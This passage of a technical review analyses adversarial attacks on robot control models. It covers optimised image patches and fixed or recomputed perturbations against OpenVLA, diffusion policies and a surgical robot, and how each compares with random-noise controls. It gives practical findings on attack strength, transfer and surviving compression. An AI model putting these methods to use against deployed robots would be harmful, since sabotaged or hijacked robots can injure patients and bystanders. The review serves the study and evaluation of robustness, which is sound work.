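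| Natural-looking patch | Size, position, visible structure | Any structured picture would do | Han and colleagues; Fu and colleagues |
| Shuffled pixels | Size, position, exact colours | Colour and contrast are enough | Suggestion |
| Same patch, moved | Content | The damage depends on what the patch covers | Wang, Xu and Li, for detection only |

### Dividing the drop in success

Let $S_0$ be the success rate without a patch, $S_{\text{rand}}$ the rate with a random patch and $S_{\text{opt}}$ the rate with the optimised one. The total drop then splits into two parts:

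$$S_0 - S_{\text{opt}} = \underbrace{(S_0 - S_{\text{rand}})}_{\text{occlusion}} + \underbrace{(S_{\text{rand}} - S_{\text{opt}})}_{\text{content}}.$$

The effect of the patch's content is the adversarial excess, which is the damage beyond what a random control patch causes. The remaining damage is called occlusion, although it also includes the effect of the random patch's unusual appearance.

Wu and colleagues report all three rates for EDPA, an attack Xu and colleagues developed, with the patch in view for the whole episode. Wu and colleagues also test removing the patch partway through, which raises separate questions about timing. The last column below gives the fall in success rate from the random patch to the optimised patch, as a fraction of the rate under the random patch, $(S_{\text{rand}} - S_{\text{opt}})/S_{\text{rand}}$.

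| Policy and suite | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch | Occlusion, points | Content, points | Remaining successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 91.0% | 80.0% | 9.0% | 11.0 | 71.0 | 89% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 94.0% | 95.0% | 20.0% | −1.0 | 75.0 | 79% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 54.2% | 24.2% | 0.8% | 30.0 | 23.4 | 97% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, most of the damage clearly comes from the patch's content rather than from occlusion. On the Goal suite, the success rate was one percentage point higher with the random patch than with no patch, which is practically no effect, while the optimised patch removed about four in five successes. On Long, the random patch lowered the success rate by 11 points, but this estimate is imprecise. If each rate comes from 100 independent episodes, the 95% interval is about 1 to 21 points. The effect of the content is so much larger that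 this uncertainty hardly matters.

Xu and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on the same two suites, with 500 episodes per suite and three random seeds. Going by their failure rates for OpenVLA-OFT, occlusion accounts for 2.3 percentage points of the drop in success on Goal and the patch's content for 75.7, almost the same split as in Wu and colleagues' results. On Long, occlusion accounts for 23.2 points and content for 58.3. Their random patch therefore lowered success on Long by twice as much as Wu and colleagues' did, but content still accounts for most of the drop.

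### The floor effect

The row for base OpenVLA is quite different. The random patch accounts for 30.0 of the 53.4 points lost, or 56%. But the optimised patch removed 97% of the successes that the random patch had left, so the 56% share does not show that the attack works mostly by occlusion.

Both calculations are correct. The random patch had already reduced the success rate to 24.2%, and the rate can't go below zero, so the content part could be at most 24.2 points. It was 23.4. Because of this floor effect, the optimised patch may be capable of far more damage than this comparison could measure.

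The split also counts the effect of occlusion first. Suppose the content alone would turn 97% of successes into failures, as it did with the successes left under the random patch. It would then cut the clean success rate from 54.2% to about 1.8%, a loss of 52.4 points. Counting content first would therefore attribute nearly all of the drop to content and almost none to occlusion. Nobody can test this with a patch, since a patch can't show its pattern without covering something, but the example shows that the "56% of the drop" figure depends on the order of counting as well as on the attack.

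The floor also distorts comparisons between policies. On Long, the patch's content lowered success by 71.0 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 23.4 points for base OpenVLA, but it eliminated 89% and 97%, respectively, of the successes that remained after occlusion. The percentages are the better guide to how vulnerable each policy is to the content, because the point drops mostly reflect how many successes each policy had left to lose.

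The share also has weaknesses. It doesn't show that a square of noise alone more than halved OpenVLA's successes, which anyone planning to deploy the policy would want to know. It also depends on very few runs when few succeed under the control. Wu and colleagues don't state the number of episodes for base OpenVLA, but their three percentages fit 65, 29 and 1 successes in 120 episodes. With those counts, two more successes under the optimised patch would lower the share from 97% to 90%. Papers should report both figures, and preferably the three success rates and the episode counts, from which readers can calculate either.

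Once an attack reaches the floor, the content figure in points says more about the control than about the attack, since it is roughly the success rate under the control. Three studies put a noise patch covering about 5% of the image in front of OpenVLA on the Long suite:

| Study | No patch | Noise patch | Optimised patch | Occlusion, points | Content, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 54.2% | 24.2% | 0.8% | 30.0 | 23.4 |
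| Xu and colleagues | 51.9% | 25.1% | 0.0% | 26.8 | 25.1 |
| Fu and colleagues | 54.8% | 51.4% | 0.4% | 3.4 | 51.0 |

The studies report nearly the same success rates as each other without a patch, and also with the optimised patch, although Fu and colleagues use a different attack. The noise patch, however, lowers the success rate by about 30 points in one study and 3 in another. The most likely causes are the position of the patch and the type of noise. Because the difference is so large, researchers should not reuse a random-patch baseline from another paper, even for the same policy, suite and patch size.

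### A hidden scene or an unfamiliar square

Experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Wang, Xu and Li provide a clue about what the random patch does to OpenVLA, though both groups ran them to test defences.

Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's visual encoder so that images with an optimised patch would give nearly the same features as clean images. Before retraining, a noise patch, used as a control, raised the average failure rate over the four suites from 25.3% to 46.7%. After retraining, it raised the rate only from 26.8% to 27.2%. Retraining can't recover an object that the patch hides completely, so if the noise patch had caused most of the extra failures that way, they should have remained. Most of the original 21-point increase must therefore have come from the encoder's reaction to an unfamiliar patch, or from partial occlusion that a better encoder could handle. The defence was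 much less effective against the optimised patch, with which 65.8% of runs still failed after retraining.

Wang, Xu and Li make the encoder ignore the patch without changing the encoder's weights. Their software compares where the arm should appear in the image, according to the joint sensors, with where the encoder's features look like a robot. When the two don't match, it finds the regions responsible and stops the encoder from using them. The patch still covers part of the scene, but its content no longer affects the encoder's features for the rest of the image. Under a patch from UADA, an attack that maximises errors in the predicted action, OpenVLA completed no tasks in any suite. With masking, it completed 64.3% on average under the patch and 68.0% without it. Hiding part of the scene therefore lowered OpenVLA's success rate by perhaps four percentage points.

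This estimate is rough because each suite had only 100 episodes and the software may mask too much or too little. A small test on a real arm is consistent with the estimate. The robot put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with an optimised patch, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

"Occlusion", then, is probably a misleading name for the random patch's effect on OpenVLA. An easy test would be to put a plain grey square in the same place, which should cause far fewer failures if the speckle is what causes them.

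### What the content does to the policy

Most explanations of why the patch's content matters concern how the robot sees its own arm. To move the gripper to the milk, a policy has to work out from the image where the gripper is. Fu and colleagues argue that this step is a weak point in many vision-language-action models, and that a patch can make a policy plan from the wrong starting position. Joint sensors could in principle supply the correct position, but OpenVLA infers it from the camera image alone.

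Xu and colleagues saw arm-like structures in the optimised patches from every attack they tried, including attacks whose loss has nothing to do with the arm. They suggest that the encoder overfits to robot arms, because nearly every third-person training image contains one. But how a patch looks to people is weak evidence of how a neural network processes it, especially since people often see shapes in noise.

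Attention maps, which show how strongly a model draws on each part of the image, are somewhat better evidence. Xu and colleagues compared them for OpenVLA with the patch in the top left corner. With a noise patch, the first-layer attention for the three instruction words they sampled stayed largely where it was, on the arm and the objects. The optimised patch drew most of it into the corner. Both patches covered the same pixels, so the shift comes from the content. In Fu and colleagues' maps, attention splits between a UADA patch and the real arm.

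#### A picture of an arm as a control

Fu and colleagues also tested an unoptimised picture of a robot arm. On OpenVLA's Spatial suite, the robot failed 16.0% of runs without a patch, 26.8% with noise, 66.2% with the arm picture and 100% with their optimised patch.

The measured effect of the optimised patch's content depends on the control. It is 73.2 points against noise and 33.8 against the arm picture. Both figures are valid, but the first measures the effect of everything in the pattern, while the second measures how much optimisation adds to a photograph that an attacker could print without access to the policy. A researcher who used an arm picture as a "harmless" natural image would badly understate the effect of the content, so a natural-looking control should not show a robot.

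The arm picture had much less effect on other policies. Averaged over four suites, it raised UniVLA's failure rate from 5.1% to 10.3% and CronusVLA's from 8.3% to 10.0%. Noise alone raised them to 6.9% and 9.6%. But Fu and colleagues' optimised patch, built on OpenVLA, made UniVLA fail in 73.6% of runs, so looking like an arm to a human can't fully explain the patch's effect.

Some other attacks also look weaker when compared with the same controls. When Fu and colleagues built patches from real-robot recordings and tested them on 12 simulated policies, the earlier attacks caused average failure rates of 18% to 21%, compared with 16.1% for noise and 23.5% for the arm picture. Without these controls, readers would attribute the failures to optimisation, although most also occur with noise or with no patch at all.

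#### Two tests of the explanation

Fu and colleagues designed the VLA-Hijack attack to make the encoder's features differ from the clean ones, especially in regions that normally receive much attention, and to make the patch's features resemble those of an arm. They call the first goal suppression of the real arm. When they removed it from the loss, the failure rate on UniVLA fell to near the baseline. Removing either of the two methods used for the second goal also weakened the attack.

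They read this as confirmation that the real arm has to disappear from the policy's view. But the loss pushes features away from their clean values everywhere, with weights from 1 for the least attended region to 3 for the most attended. The attended regions include the target object as well as the arm. Wang, Xu and Li found that the patch changes features across much of the image. The ablation shows that VLA-Hijack needs this general disruption, but not that the arm is the part that matters. A version that spared the arm and disrupted an equally large region elsewhere would have tested that.

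Wang, Xu and Li came closer with an attack that had to leave the robot alone. They began with UADA and added a penalty for changing the encoder's features at the image regions that contain the robot:

$$P = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{k \in R} \frac{\|z'_k - z_k\|^2}{\|z_k\|^2}.$$

Here $R$ is the set of robot regions, and $z_k$ and $z'_k$ are the features of region $k$ without and with the patch. The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a small $\lambda$, the patch distorted the robot's features and the attack usually succeeded. As $\lambda$ increased, the patch preserved more of those features and the attack's success rate fell to around that of a noise patch. The effect of the patch's content therefore shrank to roughly zero, while the effect of occlusion remained.

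This supports the idea that the attack works by disturbing the policy's view of the robot, but the penalty's weight may simply have been too high. Any penalty will ruin an attack if its weight is high enough, because the optimiser then reduces the penalty at the expense of the attack. The test lacks a control that applies the same penalty to an equal number of background regions. If the attack survived that control, the effect would be specific to the robot's features. The test also covers only one attack on one policy and one suite.

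In another experiment, Wang, Xu and Li inserted a second, ordinary-looking robot arm into the image. OpenVLA's success rate on Spatial fell from 78% to 6%, and that of π0, which also receives joint readings, fell from 95% to 59%. These are large drops for an image without an adversarial pattern, but the extra arm also covers part of the scene, and Wang, Xu and Li report no control with an equally large object that isn't a robot.

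There is fairly good evidence that optimised patches disturb OpenVLA's view of its own arm, but little evidence that they must do so to work. Wang, Xu and Li themselves point out that an attack on a particular task could alter how a policy perceives an object without affecting its view of the arm. That seems the more natural way to make a robot fetch the tomato sauce instead of the milk, since the policy still needs to know where its gripper is.

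### Covering part of the patch

Objects can also cover the patch when it lies in the scene, for example as a tablecloth with plates on it. This is a separate issue from what the patch hides. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks policies that produce an intermediate plan before they act. GraspVLA draws a box around the object to grasp, MolmoAct predicts a path, and InstructVLA writes out the next subtask. The patch changes the plan so that the robot targets an object the attacker chose.

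Occlusion is a minor concern in this attack because a robot with a blocked view often fails but rarely completes the attacker's task by accident. On average, the robot completed the attacker's task in 1.6% of runs with random noise and 52.5% with the optimised patch, so nearly all of the effect comes from the patch's content.

In simulation, Huang and colleagues then covered 10%, 25% or 50% of the patch, at its edge or its centre. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the attacker's task.

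| Part of the patch covered | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, 10% | 44.4 | 62.9 | 8.6 |
| Edge, 25% | 0.0 | 17.1 | 0.0 |
| Edge, 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Centre, 10% | 2.8 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Centre, 25% | 0.0 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Centre, 50% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The attack depends on a large part of the pattern being visible, and on the centre more than the edge. Covering the central tenth of the patch almost eliminated the attack's effect on MolmoAct. The covered patch still blocks the camera's view of the table underneath, so the weaker steering must come from hiding part of the pattern.

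The table has no row for an uncovered patch. The main results, where the attack reached 33.7% on InstructVLA, are a poor substitute because they are averages over several tasks. Using them as the baseline would imply that covering a tenth of the patch's edge nearly doubled the attack's success. The table's percentages are also coarse. Most are consistent with about 35 runs per condition, so 8.6% would be three runs.

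The attack was less fragile on a real robot. With objects standing on a large printed tablecloth, Huang and colleagues' patches steered GraspVLA to the attacker's object in 19 of 50 trials with one optimisation method and 17 of 50 with another. In simulation, covering a tenth of the patch nearly stopped the attack on the same policy. The tasks and patch sizes differ, so the two results don't contradict each other, but the simulated percentages can't serve as general thresholds. A tester who lays a patch on a table should record how much of it the camera can see during the run, because an attack that fails when a plate covers a quarter of the patch might still succeed when the whole patch is visible.

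## Making tasks fail with a perturbation computed in advance

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail can often succeed with a perturbation computed beforehand and never adjusted. In the experiments that tried both, fixed perturbations usually did more than half as much damage as recomputed ones, and sometimes just as much. The robot looks again every fraction of a second, so it has many chances to correct itself. A one-dimensional example shows why these may not be enough.

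### An error that the robot keeps correcting and never removes

Suppose the gripper has to come down within 1 cm of a carton's centre to grasp it. Let $e_t$ be its sideways error in centimetres at prediction $t$. With each new image the policy removes a fifth of the error, while the perturbation adds an action error $b$:

$$e_{t+1} = 0.8\,e_t + b.$$

If $b$ is always 0.5 cm to the left, the error grows from zero to 0.5, 0.9 and then 1.22 cm, so the gripper is outside the tolerance by the third prediction. The error stops growing when the correction exactly cancels the push:

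$$0.2\,e = 0.5, \qquad e = 2.5 \text{ cm}.$$

At that point the robot still moves half a centimetre back towards the carton at every prediction, and the perturbation undoes it every time.

Now suppose the push has the same size but goes left or right at random, independently at each prediction. The errors partly cancel, and their standard deviation settles at

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2}} \approx 0.83 \text{ cm}.$$

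The gripper is then within 1 cm of the centre about three-quarters of the time, so the robot will probably pick up the carton even though each action is as wrong as before.

The example's main assumption is that $b$ is the same in every state. A fixed perturbation doesn't guarantee this, because the policy processes it together with a different scene each time. If the perturbation pushed left on 70% of predictions and right on the other 30%, the average push would be 0.2 cm and the average error 1 cm, at the edge of the tolerance. An attacker who saw each image could replace the perturbation whenever it was about to push the wrong way, and so produce the full 2.5 cm error. But if the fixed perturbation pushed left 90% of the time, the average error would be 2 cm, and an attacker who only wanted the grasp to fail would gain little from feedback. Feedback should therefore matter most when a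 fixed perturbation pushes inconsistently and the task tolerates larger errors.

The error also depends on the correction factor. If the policy removed more than half of the error at each prediction, the error would stay under 1 cm. If it removed none, the error would grow by 0.5 cm at every prediction. The factor isn't constant in real policies, which correct well near the positions in the demonstrations and worse elsewhere. The perturbation may also interfere with the correction.

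There is some evidence that a fixed perturbation can push a robot consistently. In the PushT experiment by Yin and colleagues, one directional patch moved the robot steadily off course for 150 steps while the scene changed. Most other studies report mainly success rates, which show whether the perturbation made the robot fail but not how constant the push was.

### Diffusion policies under fixed and recomputed noise

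Image-classification researchers first showed in 2017 that a single pattern could make a network mislabel many different photographs. They called such patterns universal adversarial perturbations. Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) compared fixed and recomputed noise on diffusion policies in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*. They attacked 20 published policies, half with a transformer and half with a convolutional network, trained on six simulated tasks, and ran 50 episodes per condition.

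Both kinds of noise could change each pixel by at most 0.03, a little under 8 brightness levels out of 255. The fixed noise was optimised over ten passes through the training data, while the recomputed noise took 50 gradient steps on the current images before every prediction. The untargeted version of each attack was optimised to make the predicted actions wrong in any way. The targeted version was optimised to push every component of the action to the same extreme value, but in its tables the study still scored it by whether the robot failed.

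The table below shows percentages averaged over the ten sets of demonstrations. It counts the PushT score, the share of the target area the block covers, as a success rate.

| Condition | Transformer policies | Convolutional policies |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84 | 91 |
| Random noise | 82 | 88 |
| Fixed noise, untargeted | 24 | 44 |
| Recomputed noise, untargeted | 15 | 31 |
| Fixed noise, targeted | 23 | 59 |
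| Recomputed noise, targeted | 1 | 31 |

Random noise did almost nothing, so nearly all of the damage came from the optimised pattern. In the untargeted version, fixed noise lowered the transformer policies' scores by 58 points more than random noise did, while recomputed noise lowered them by 67 points more. For the convolutional policies, the figures were 44 and 57 points. An attacker who never observed the robot therefore achieved between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the effect of recomputing the noise.

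The averages hide large differences between tasks. When the task was to move a hammer between two boxes, untargeted fixed noise reduced all four policies' success rates to zero, so recomputing the noise could not lower them further. In Square, where the robot fits a square nut over a peg, one convolutional policy succeeded in 76% of runs with random noise, 68% with fixed noise and 8% with recomputed noise, so fixed noise did little more than random noise. In Lift, where the robot only has to raise a block, both convolutional policies succeeded in at least 98% of runs under every attack.

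The results on Lift also give some support to the one-dimensional example. For one transformer policy, 62% of runs still succeeded under the untargeted recomputed noise, but only 2% did under the targeted version. The untargeted attack makes each prediction wrong in no particular direction, so its errors may partly cancel, while the targeted attack pushes the same way every time. The fixed version of the targeted attack left 94% of runs successful on the same policy, presumably because one pattern could not keep producing the same push as the scene changed. This is my interpretation of the success rates, as the study doesn't report the direction of the errors over a run.

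The simulator helped the recomputed attack considerably, because the simulated robot waited while each perturbation was computed. For Lift, this took between 1.3 and 1.8 seconds, even though Chen and colleagues had replaced the obvious loss with one that was much faster to compute. The obvious loss, which attacks the final action through the whole chain of denoising rounds, took about 70 seconds.

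A fixed patch did less damage than fixed noise. In four of the tasks, Chen and colleagues also placed a textured patch, covering about 5% of the training image, at random positions on the table. Average success fell from 93% without a patch to 72% with a random texture and 50% with an optimised one. So about half of the drop with the optimised patch would have happened with a random texture too.

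### Five kinds of policy on the same tasks

*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (Kalra, Patil and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to other policies trained by behaviour cloning. Vanilla BC predicts an action directly from the image. LSTM-GMM adds a memory and outputs a mixture of possible actions. Implicit behaviour cloning (IBC) scores many candidate actions and chooses the best. VQ-BeT chooses from a learned set of short movements. The fifth is a diffusion policy.

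For the fixed perturbation, the optimiser maximises the policy's training loss over the recorded demonstrations. An earlier version of the paper also tests perturbations recomputed from each image with 40 gradient steps. Both types have a bound of 16/256, about twice what Chen and colleagues allowed. The random control is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to that bound. The noise exceeds the bound at about a third of pixels, so the control is not too weak.

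The next table gives average success on Lift and the average score on PushT, in percent. Where two tables in the paper report values more than a few points apart for the same fixed attack, it lists both.

| Policy | Lift, random | Lift, fixed | Lift, recomputed | PushT, random | PushT, fixed | PushT, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 96 | 0 or 21 | 48 | 60 | 10 | 8 |
| LSTM-GMM | 84 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 9 | 0 |
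| IBC | 80 | 64 or 85 | 21 | 64 | 14 or 63 | 38 |
| Diffusion policy | 100 | 0 | 25 | 82 | 14 | 23 |
| VQ-BeT | 98 | 0 | 8 | 55 | 8 | 10 |

On Lift, the fixed perturbation did more damage than the recomputed one for three of the five policies. Only IBC clearly withstood the fixed perturbation but not the recomputed one. On PushT, the two attacks were about equally effective against every policy except IBC, for which conflicting values prevent a comparison.

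An attacker who can change the perturbation at every step can also leave it unchanged, so the best online attack can't do worse than the fixed one. A worse result reflects poor optimisation rather than harm from feedback. Here the online attack used 40 optimisation steps to increase the error of each prediction separately, which may not be the best way to make a whole run fail. The fixed perturbation benefited from many passes over the data, and its effect may also have been more consistent. A comparison like this therefore gives only a lower limit on how much feedback could help an attacker.

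The unexplained differences between tables are a reason for some caution. The current version of the paper concentrates on fixed perturbations and reports that attacks with full access to the policy cut average success by at least 65% across all tasks and algorithms. It also describes VQ-BeT as one of the more resilient policies, whereas the earlier version called it the most susceptible. It seems safe to conclude that fixed perturbations can defeat most of these policies, but not to rank the policies by robustness.

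### Patches fitted to the first second or two

The constant-push explanation is harder to apply to a patch on a vision-language-action model, because the model also receives an instruction. Still, several attacks make most runs fail with one patch that stays in place for the whole run. Under the attack by Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT lost most of its original success rate, while random patches of the same size caused a smaller drop. In *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, most of the fixed patches that drove a single action component to zero made OpenVLA fail in at least 87% of runs.

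Both attacks used recordings of many complete runs. Wang and colleagues studied how little the attacker needs to see. Their patch covers 42 by 42 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, and the optimiser uses only the first 10 to 40 frames of the run. The table gives OpenVLA's raw failure rate, in percent, under their method and under their version of UADA, which lacks the additions described below.

| Frames seen | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average | UADA, average |
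|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.4 | 83.2 | 47.0 | 71.0 | 58.7 | 23.6 |
| 20 | 70.4 | 86.4 | 60.2 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 42.4 |
| 30 | 73.8 | 90.7 | 72.8 | 86.6 | 81.0 | 58.9 |
| 40 | 72.4 | 89.7 | 71.7 | 89.1 | 80.7 | 56.5 |

Thirty frames, or 1.5 seconds at 20 frames per second, worked as well as forty. The method was about as effective on Hume, a VLA with a different architecture, where 84% of runs failed after the attacker had seen 30 frames. So the images at the start of a run seem to contain enough information to build a patch that still works after the arm has moved.

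The patch's mechanism fits the one-dimensional example fairly well. The optimiser samples 100 possible directions of movement and picks the one that would bend the robot's path most sharply. It then trains the patch to turn the predicted action towards that direction in all available frames. Another term in the loss moves the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction. Without the directional term, the average failure rate with 30 frames falls from 81% to 67%, and without the attention term it falls to 64%. In most runs on the Long suite, the patch changed the direction of the first action after it appeared by 30 to 60 degrees.

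When the attacker saw only ten frames, the Spatial suite was the most resistant. Wang and colleagues suggest that its short, tightly constrained movements let the robot correct small errors before the task ends. In the example above, this would mean that the robot removes a larger share of the error at each prediction.

But the experiment lacks a random patch for comparison, which matters more here than in most experiments because the software places the patch where the model's attention to the instruction is greatest. That is likely to be on or near an object the robot has to handle, so the patch may work partly by hiding it. Wang and colleagues found this placement more effective than a random one, but we would expect that whether or not hiding the object contributes. The missing failure rate without a patch also matters here, because UADA's average with ten frames is almost exactly OpenVLA's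 23.5% without an attack in the DURA results. UADA may therefore have had no effect in that condition.

The timing also favors the attacker more than it seems to. Building the patch from 30 frames took 47 to 53 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, but even the longest LIBERO run ends after 26 seconds. An attacker would need to wait for the robot to repeat the task, then use the patch on a new run instead of the rest of the old one.

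### Fixed and responsive attacks on a surgical robot

Jin and colleagues provide the most direct physical evidence, because they tested, on the same tasks and policies, a fixed perturbation and two that adapt to each image. They used a da Vinci research system for foam removal and suturing. In their conclusion, they report 620 physical trials and an average drop in success of 61%, but we can't tell from that average how well a fixed perturbation works.

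The table gives the number of successes in ten trials for the attacks meant only to disrupt the robot. The gradient search computes the recomputed perturbation on each image, and the small generator network produces the generated one.

| Task and policy | No attack | Random noise | Fixed | Recomputed | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam, ACT | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Foam, diffusion policy | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
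| Foam, π0 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, ACT | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, diffusion policy | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Suturing, π0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 60 | 43 | 40 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed perturbation lowered success from 72% to 28%, a drop of 43 percentage points. Random noise accounts for about 5 of those points. The two responsive attacks each reduced success to zero. If we treat the trials as independent, the 95% interval for success is about 18% to 41% under the fixed perturbation and 0 to about 6% under each responsive attack. The gap between the fixed and responsive attacks is too large to be chance.

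The study also ran all three methods in a steering mode. The fixed perturbation caused nearly as many task failures in this mode as in the other, with the policies succeeding in 20 of 60 trials. They succeeded in 2 with the recomputed perturbation and 1 with the generated one. The published 61% is the average drop, in percentage points, over all three methods and both modes. Only a third of the attacked trials behind that figure used a fixed perturbation, so citing it for a precomputed attack would overstate the effect by about half. The paper's text also misstates the average disruption for π0 as 67%, where the tables give 57%.

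A perturbation that fails to move a robot where the attacker wants can still stop it from completing its task. The project page for an earlier version, *Adversarial Attacks on Learned Policies for Surgical Robotic Tasks*, labels a video of the fixed steering attack "Ineffective". The label is fair for steering, since the fixed perturbation shifted the chosen joint by at most 0.7%, but the same mode still cut π0's successes in the foam task from 7 to 3.

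#### Were the attacks equally strong?

The gap between 17 successes and none would measure the value of feedback only if the attacks were otherwise alike, but they are constrained differently. Jin and colleagues include the same kind of bound in their formulas for the fixed and recomputed perturbations. The generated perturbation has no hard limit, only a penalty that encourages it to look like a change in brightness, contrast or gamma.

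Structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, gives a rough measure of how much each attack altered the images. In the foam task, the fixed perturbation scored 0.94 to 0.95 and the recomputed one 0.96 to 0.97, so the recomputed attack altered the images slightly less and still removed all 11 remaining successes. In suturing, the fixed perturbation scored 0.97 and the recomputed one 0.91 to 0.94, so a larger change to the images may explain part of the gap between the two attacks' results there. The generated perturbation scored as low as 0.68 in the foam task.

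The foam task therefore gives the fairer comparison between fixed and recomputed perturbations, but the gradient search also delays the images, by several seconds for π0 and the diffusion policy. A robot acting on images that old might fail without any perturbation. The random-noise control doesn't test this, because the noise takes only 0.1 milliseconds to apply. An easy way to test it would be to delay each unaltered image by as long as the search takes and count the failures.

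For ACT, the recomputed perturbation came with a delay of only about 84 milliseconds, and successes still fell from 6 to 0. A difference that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such comparisons. The generated perturbation also eliminated every success, with a delay of at most 8 milliseconds in the foam task. It altered the images much more, but the recomputed one did not, so neither delay nor larger image changes alone explains both results. Responding to the current image therefore probably causes more failures here, although how many more is uncertain.

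#### How the runs went wrong

ACT and π0 tended to overshoot early, with the gripper abruptly moving far beyond where it should have gone. The diffusion policy moved smoothly, but its errors built up until it missed the foam or held the needle at a bad angle. This gradual failure is closer to the one-dimensional example, while the early overshoots suggest errors too large for gradual build-up to matter.

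Suturing was the more fragile task, with 6 successes out of 30 under the fixed perturbation, compared with 11 out of 30 for the foam task. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the small margin for error when the needle goes in. With less tolerance, a smaller constant error is enough to make the task fail. The same pattern appears in simulation, where the most resistant policies were those lifting a block.

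The attacker may also prefer the fixed perturbation because the attack seems harder to notice. In the informal test with nine students, viewers took 6.3 seconds on average to notice something wrong under the fixed attack and 1.8 seconds under the recomputed one. The attacked paths deviated from a clean run by about 12 mm under both attacks, and by 43 mm with the generated perturbation.

### Weaker perturbations, other policies and unseen tasks

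In all of these results, the attacker computed the perturbation for the same policy and task it was tested on, with a generous bound on its size. The conclusion that attackers don't need feedback should still hold when each of these conditions changes.

#### Less room for the perturbation

With a tighter bound, even a recomputed perturbation can fail. Chen and colleagues varied the bound in attacks on a transformer policy for Lift, and the policy's success rate was 100% at 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 32% at 0.05. So for this policy, access to every image did not help an attacker limited to changes of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. However, Kalra and colleagues found that fixed perturbations at 4/256 still did substantial damage to VQ-BeT, LSTM-GMM and their diffusion policy. Evidently, no bound is safe or dangerous for all policies.

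An attacker also needs enough computing time to benefit from feedback. On the same Lift policy, fixed noise left 80% of runs successful. Recomputed noise left 94% successful with 10 gradient steps per prediction, 80% with 20 and 66% with 50, so it was less effective than fixed noise at 10 steps and no better at 20.

Kalra and colleagues found that a diffusion policy became more robust to a fixed perturbation on Lift when it used longer action chunks, executing more actions from each prediction. They suggest that the policy then uses fewer altered images, so the errors have fewer chances to compound. However, very long chunks also make the policy slower to recover from its own mistakes.

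#### The wrong policy

Attackers often can't get the exact weights of the policy they want to attack. Kalra and colleagues applied each fixed perturbation to the four policies it was not built for. The table shows the average success or score, in percent, over the five target policies.

| Perturbation | Lift | PushT |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 92 | 64 |
| Fixed, built on another policy | 77 | 32 |
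| Fixed, built on the same policy | 13 | 11 |

On Lift, transferred attacks harmed almost only LSTM-GMM. The other four policies averaged 92% success under a perturbation computed for another policy, compared with 94% under random noise. On PushT, transfer halved the average score. The current version of the paper reports that transferred attacks reduced success by up to 88% on Lift, 99% on Can (moving a drinks can into a bin), and 100% on Square. Those figures are for the most successful pairs, so they don't show the typical effect.

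Transfer was also asymmetric. In the earlier version's results for Square, the perturbation built on the diffusion policy reduced vanilla BC and LSTM-GMM to zero, but no other policy's perturbation brought the diffusion policy below 94%. A larger image encoder could prevent transfer even when the algorithm was the same. In Lift, perturbations built on a ResNet-18 encoder had no effect on a diffusion policy with a ResNet-50 encoder, though on PushT they lowered every policy's score by 31% to 68%.

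#### The wrong task

How well a fixed perturbation works also depends on the images used to build it. When Kalra and colleagues applied perturbations built for Lift to Can, success fell by 50% for vanilla BC, 45% for the diffusion policy, 40% for LSTM-GMM and not at all for VQ-BeT. Perturbations built for Can reduced success to zero. The Lift perturbations had even less effect on Square, where vanilla BC's success rose by 40%, possibly by chance. IBC rarely succeeds at either task without an attack, so its results mean little.

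Jin and colleagues likewise found that a fixed perturbation built from the foam recordings did poorly on suturing with π0. They suggest that it can't adapt to images unlike those it was built from. Ye and colleagues built a fixed perturbation from trial runs and showed that collecting better images can help without live feedback, but this works only if the attacker can rehearse the task.

#### What a responsive attack would gain

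A fixed perturbation's failure to transfer to another policy doesn't by itself show that the attacker needs feedback. A gradient attack that recomputes the perturbation also needs the policy's weights, and it needs them during the run. With the wrong weights, the attacker would recompute the wrong perturbation at every step.

The generator network is a partial exception. Jin and colleagues trained one against ACT on suturing, and it still disrupted the task when applied to π0, while the fixed perturbation from ACT transferred poorly. However, the generator did not transfer well from the foam task to suturing. Its perturbations also survived JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from an image. With compression, ACT's successes in the foam task rose from 6 to 8 out of 10 under the fixed perturbation and from 0 to 3 under the recomputed one, but stayed at 0 under the generated one. Patches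 seem similarly hard to remove this way, as compression reduced the average failure rate for the patches of Wang and colleagues only from 81.0% to 79.2%.

The generator's success may not come entirely from its use of the current image. Its perturbations resemble changes in lighting, and a policy trained under one set of lamps may fail under another even when nobody has optimised the change. The random-noise control doesn't test this explanation because it leaves the lighting alone. Changing the brightness and contrast by the same amount, without using the policy to choose how, would show how much of the transfer comes from feedback and how much from the policy's sensitivity to lighting.

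## Steering the robot to a chosen outcome

An attacker who wants a particular outcome has much less room for error than one who only wants the robot to fail. The perturbation must keep steering the robot toward that outcome, even from positions the robot reaches only because of the attack.

### One action, one path or one task

The simplest kind of steering aims at one action, such as keeping the gripper closed. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* trains patches for this by minimising

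$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{CE}\left(f(x', l)^I,\; y^I\right)\right].$$

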